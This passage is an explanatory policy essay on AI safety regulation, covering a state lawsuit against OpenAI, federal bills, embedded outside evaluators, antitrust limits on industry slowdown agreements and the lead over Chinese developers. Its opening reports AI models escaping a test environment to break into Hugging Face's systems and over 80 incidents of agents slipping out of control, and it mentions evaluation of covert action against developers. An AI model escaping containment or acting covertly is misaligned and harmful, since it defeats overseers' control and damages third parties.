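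Older laws can also apply to broken safety promises. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state is suing under public nuisance law and its ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the attorney general calls OpenAI's safety assurances deceptive. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

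California is seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation from OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). That is tiny for OpenAI unless the court counts very many violations. The state also wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which would hurt far more. No court has ruled yet. The complaint cites more than 80 cases in which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing, a number the state knows because OpenAI reported it. If the state wins largely on such evidence, other companies may become more careful, but they may also keep fewer records.

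### Bills in Congress

Several federal proposals would go further than the state laws. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* describes three that were under discussion in mid-September:

| Sponsors | Main content |
|---|---|
| Representatives Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | A federal framework for governing AI, which OpenAI supports |
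| Senators Thune and Cruz (Republicans) and Klobuchar (Democrat) | Mandatory safeguards for advanced models, with a federal role in testing |
| Senators Banks (Republican) and Schiff (Democrat) | A narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about serious AI threats |

The third had by then become part of the annual defence bill. A stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

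Companies are also trying to shape federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that, according to Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one bill, an industry draft from October. Bullock said it would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. That is very late to act, because a capability threshold is supposed to work before harm is imminent, while there is still time to add safeguards.

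### What outside evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026 Amodei promised that embedded evaluators would check whether Anthropic did what it claimed, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes their intended access as mostly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. The arrangements the two companies have since made differ a good deal:

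| Evaluator and company | Task | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad assessment of risks, incidents and practices | No approval needed, and METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the August risk report's chapter on biological and chemical weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
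| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | OpenAI redacts confidential information first |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's alignment tests | Nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR is in the highest tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is in the lowest, where an evaluator gets a narrow task and needs permission to publish. The evaluator with the most to say about biological thresholds therefore has the least freedom to publish, though Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights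 after the current review.

OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's team of six will work there for four months, while Transluce has six weeks and a planned follow-up in early 2027. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

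These terms fall short of the access Altman promised. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. None of the four tasks in this first trial includes deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold or whether OpenAI is following its own safety framework, so the company still makes those judgements alone.

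Auditors need enough time to make use of their access. Two METR employees and another researcher had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often incomplete, wrong or overconfident.

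Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic funds the work of at least one, Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it could lose revenue if a finding alarmed those clients. Anthropic says the funding should eventually come from a common pool or from governments.

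METR pays for its own work at Anthropic, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Critics still question its independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that part of METR's money comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. But METR has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic twice this year, which is better evidence of how it behaves than its connections are.

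More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September saying that an independent evaluator should not belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with one, or receive payment that depends on its findings. The letter doesn't cover who chooses the evaluator, which mattered a great deal in the Gujarat experiment, where auditors reported more honestly on plants that hadn't chosen them. Anthropic proposed a remedy in June, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes as a plan for a law. Evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would keep companies from shopping for the most lenient one. The companies could adopt such a system now by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the evaluators.

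### When an agreement restricts output

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as a bare agreement to sell less so that prices rise, without considering any justification. They judge most other cooperation by weighing its harm to competition against its benefits. Safety is a weak defence if the agreement works by suppressing competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court answered that an industry with such an argument should ask Congress for an exemption.

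An agreement not to release a model is close to an agreement to limit output. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes the sharing of technical threat information, which federal agencies accepted for cybersecurity in 2014, from discussions of capabilities, release dates and the pace of development. Applied to shared thresholds, this distinction suggests a rough ranking:

| What the companies agree to do | Effect on competition | Likely legal risk |
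|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks and vulnerabilities | Very little | Low |
| Use the same test and publish the results | Little, if each decides alone how to respond | Fairly low |
| Add the same safeguards above a threshold | Higher costs and perhaps later releases | Moderate |
| Stop training or withhold models above a threshold | A direct limit on what customers can buy | High |

Models of competition suggest that a shared threshold restrains companies most if crossing it causes a delay, but an agreement to delay is also the kind most likely to break the law.

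On 12 September 2026 Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Lehane was referring to talks that appeared to concern safety cooperation, while Amodei wanted permission for joint limits on speed. In November OpenAI itself proposed that developers should not pass certain limits without sufficient safeguards, which is much closer to what Amodei wanted. If the companies agreed among themselves to carry out this proposal, it would be hard to defend as mere information sharing.

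On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. They want triple damages and a court order. They may well lose, since public support for slowing down is not the same as a binding agreement to do it, but the case gives company lawyers a reason to keep any agreement vague.

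Federal officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law had room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks there is more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. But companies have little official guidance on where the limits are. According to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and the agencies had not replaced them by mid-2026.

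New guidance would help only partly, because the agencies could say what they won't prosecute but private plaintiffs could still sue. As reported, the Banks–Schiff exemption covers information sharing, so it would protect the conduct in the top row of the table but not the bottom row. A law requiring companies to hold back a model above a threshold would avoid most of the problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of an agreement with its rivals.

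### Whether common standards protect the leaders

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the best-known attack on the waiver. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but argues that a few Californian companies want to write them for everyone and decide how fast the technology advances. He calls this a cartel. Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, report that he wants solutions to come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry. The waiver has critics on both the left and the right. Hanley and Rao (2026), writing in a centre-left magazine, call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and The American Conservative argues that the rules Amodei wants would strangle new companies.

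Gomez's main historical example is bond rating. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognised three rating agencies but published no criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. The agencies were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, and they gave their highest grade to the mortgage securities that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. This is a good argument against letting developers choose and pay a small group of approved evaluators, but a weaker one against common thresholds, because the agencies failed by grading too leniently and a stricter common standard is meant to prevent such leniency.

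Compliance costs are a more direct threat to small companies. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year regardless of a developer's size, they would take 4 percent of annual revenue at a company that brings in $500 million and 0.2 percent at one that brings in $10 billion. The leading companies could also choose a test that suits their own models. In a similar case in the 1980s, American makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of the national code. The Supreme Court allowed a plastic conduit manufacturer's antitrust claim to go ahead.

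OpenAI replies that the rules should cover very few companies. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, proposes mandatory requirements for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and none for start-ups or researchers far from the frontier. A capability threshold can limit the burden on small companies almost automatically, because a company whose models are well below the threshold has to do little more than show that. Public standards would also replace the present system, in which the largest developers write their own rules.

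This answers the complaint about small companies but only partly answers a fast-growing company's complaint, because the effect depends on where the threshold lies. A threshold above every existing model stops the leaders first and lets others catch up. If the leaders have already passed it and may keep selling their models, it can keep challengers out. Leaders would like an agreement less if it covered existing models as well as new ones, but it would avoid this unfairness.

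Gomez also has an interest in the outcome, because Cohere competes with the companies he criticises and its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve compared, at 8 percent. His objection to a closed club still holds. It is a reason to have governments, independent scientists and smaller companies help choose the thresholds, and to let the leading companies supply evidence but not veto the choice.

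### Demands for enforcement from outside

Many people inside the leading companies have asked for outside help. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 employee petition, asks for "technical and governance tools" to control the pace of automated AI development but doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

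The statement's signatories disagree about what they want. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one. The statement is good evidence that people at rival companies feel the same competitive pressure, but their disagreement makes it weak evidence that they would accept any particular threshold.

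Amodei set out something more definite on 30 November. His outline for a federal law has five parts, which La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarises:

1. Companies must assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
2. Government agencies or authorised third parties test models and can block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
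3. Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's check the company's safeguards.
4. A company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it uses a new model to develop the next one.
5. Regulators can block the training or deployment of a model that passes certain capability thresholds without safeguards to match.

The fifth part comes closest to a fully shared threshold, because a regulator would apply the same consequence to every company. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they follow the rules. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

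Anthropic has adopted weaker versions of some of these measures on its own. It postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, moved more than 100 employees from capability work to safety and alignment, and now waits 14 days, rather than 60 to 90, before it uses a new model for capability research. Anthropic finished three models between July and October, roughly one every month or month and a half. At that rate, a 60-day wait would end after the next model was finished, so researchers would always be working with an older one. A 14-day wait would still leave them several weeks to use each new model to develop its successor.

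Critics object to both the proposal and its author. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks that even the longer wait would let progress accelerate dramatically. Westover and Sheffield argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict the dangers of a future model, so regulators could end up officially approving risky development. Bullock agrees with many of the ideas but predicts that Anthropic will oppose strong bills in practice. A federal bill based on Amodei's proposal would test that prediction, since Anthropic would have to support it or explain why not.

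President Trump, who wants AI companies to police themselves, called the safety concerns a hoax and attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's efforts to slow development, according to Business Today. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, answers that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, made a simple case for self-policing when he said that a company should not release a product if it isn't confident the product is safe, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*.

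This view is partly right, because a developer knows its own models best and an inflexible official test could soon be out of date. Huang's advice works well for products that mainly endanger their buyers, because customers will punish a careless seller. It works less well if most of the harm falls on strangers or happens before release, as it did at Hugging Face.

The government has also intervened directly. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because they thought it had similar capabilities. Nolan describes these decisions as having few rules and little transparency. The government was in effect applying one unpublished threshold to both companies, so neither could know in advance whether its next model would exceed it.

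### Companies that would not sign

Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't join the Seoul commitments, and no Chinese company signed the White House accord. Amodei argues that American companies should not slow down if Chinese ones are free to continue. How much the Chinese companies' absence matters depends on how far behind they are and how much of their progress comes from following the American ones.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. That figure compares public release dates. It probably understates the gap, because American companies often hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, and the newsletter's analyst adds about two months to account for this. The analyst estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn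 from American models.

That larger figure comes mostly from computing power. The top American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies make up roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They can also buy training data more cheaply a few months after the leaders do, and copy methods that have already worked.

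A simple calculation shows how long an agreement could last before outsiders caught up. Let L be the lead in months, s the members' pace as a fraction of normal, and v the outsiders' pace on the same scale. The lead then lasts for L/(v − s) months. With a lead of seven months:

| Members' pace | Outsiders' pace | Months until outsiders catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Normal | 7 |
| Half | Normal | 14 |
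| Half | Three quarters | 28 |
| Half | Half | Never |

The outsiders' pace matters as much as the size of the lead. If they depend on copying American models, a slowdown in America will slow them too, which is why ChinaTalk concludes that pacing is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. This effect would probably weaken as the gap closed, because outsiders would have less to copy and would have to rely on their own research. The lead could also end immediately if a model were stolen.

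Amodei hopes that a slowdown could give "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If members delayed by one year and outsiders seven months behind kept their normal pace, the outsiders would reach those levels five months before the members. If the outsiders were 13 or 14 months behind, they would arrive a month or two after the members. A two-year delay is longer than either lead, so it would work only if outsiders slowed down too. Anthropic's six-week postponement uses up only about a fifth of a seven-month lead.

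Holding finished models back from the public gives up less of the lead than slowing their development. A company that delays release by six months can continue its research, while its followers lose about six months of new models to learn from. According to ChinaTalk, this might even widen the gap. However, a delay would do little about the danger of automated AI research, because the company's own staff could still use the unreleased model.

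American developers are also trying to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning and flagging suspicious use have cut the data lost to distillation by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around these measures. Programming may be the hardest ability to protect, because customers need to see the code a model writes and can check it by running it. Coding ability is also central to cyberattacks and automated AI research.

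Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it or add a filter to every copy, so a threshold has to apply before release. A single powerful open model also weakens the agreement for everyone else, because it raises moving baselines and may trigger rival clauses. Lehane argues that the strictest rules need not cover most open models yet, because they compete on cost and control and are not at the frontier. But he expects open models to approach today's frontier. A threshold based on capability would eventually apply to them, whoever makes them, if a government could enforce it.

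An agreement could help governments and businesses even if firms outside it ignore it. If Chinese and open models reach a given level about seven months after the leaders, a prompt declaration that a member's model has crossed a threshold also warns that anyone may soon have the same ability. A hospital or power company could use those months to fix its software. If an American developer played down the crossing, hospitals and power companies would lose some of that time.

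China might accept narrower terms than a general slowdown. Amodei suggests starting with tests for dangerous abilities before release and a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and leaving a limit on automated AI research for later. Biological weapons are a promising place to begin because an epidemic would threaten both China and the United States. Verification would still be difficult, since inspectors would need access to unreleased models in a country that has little reason to trust them.
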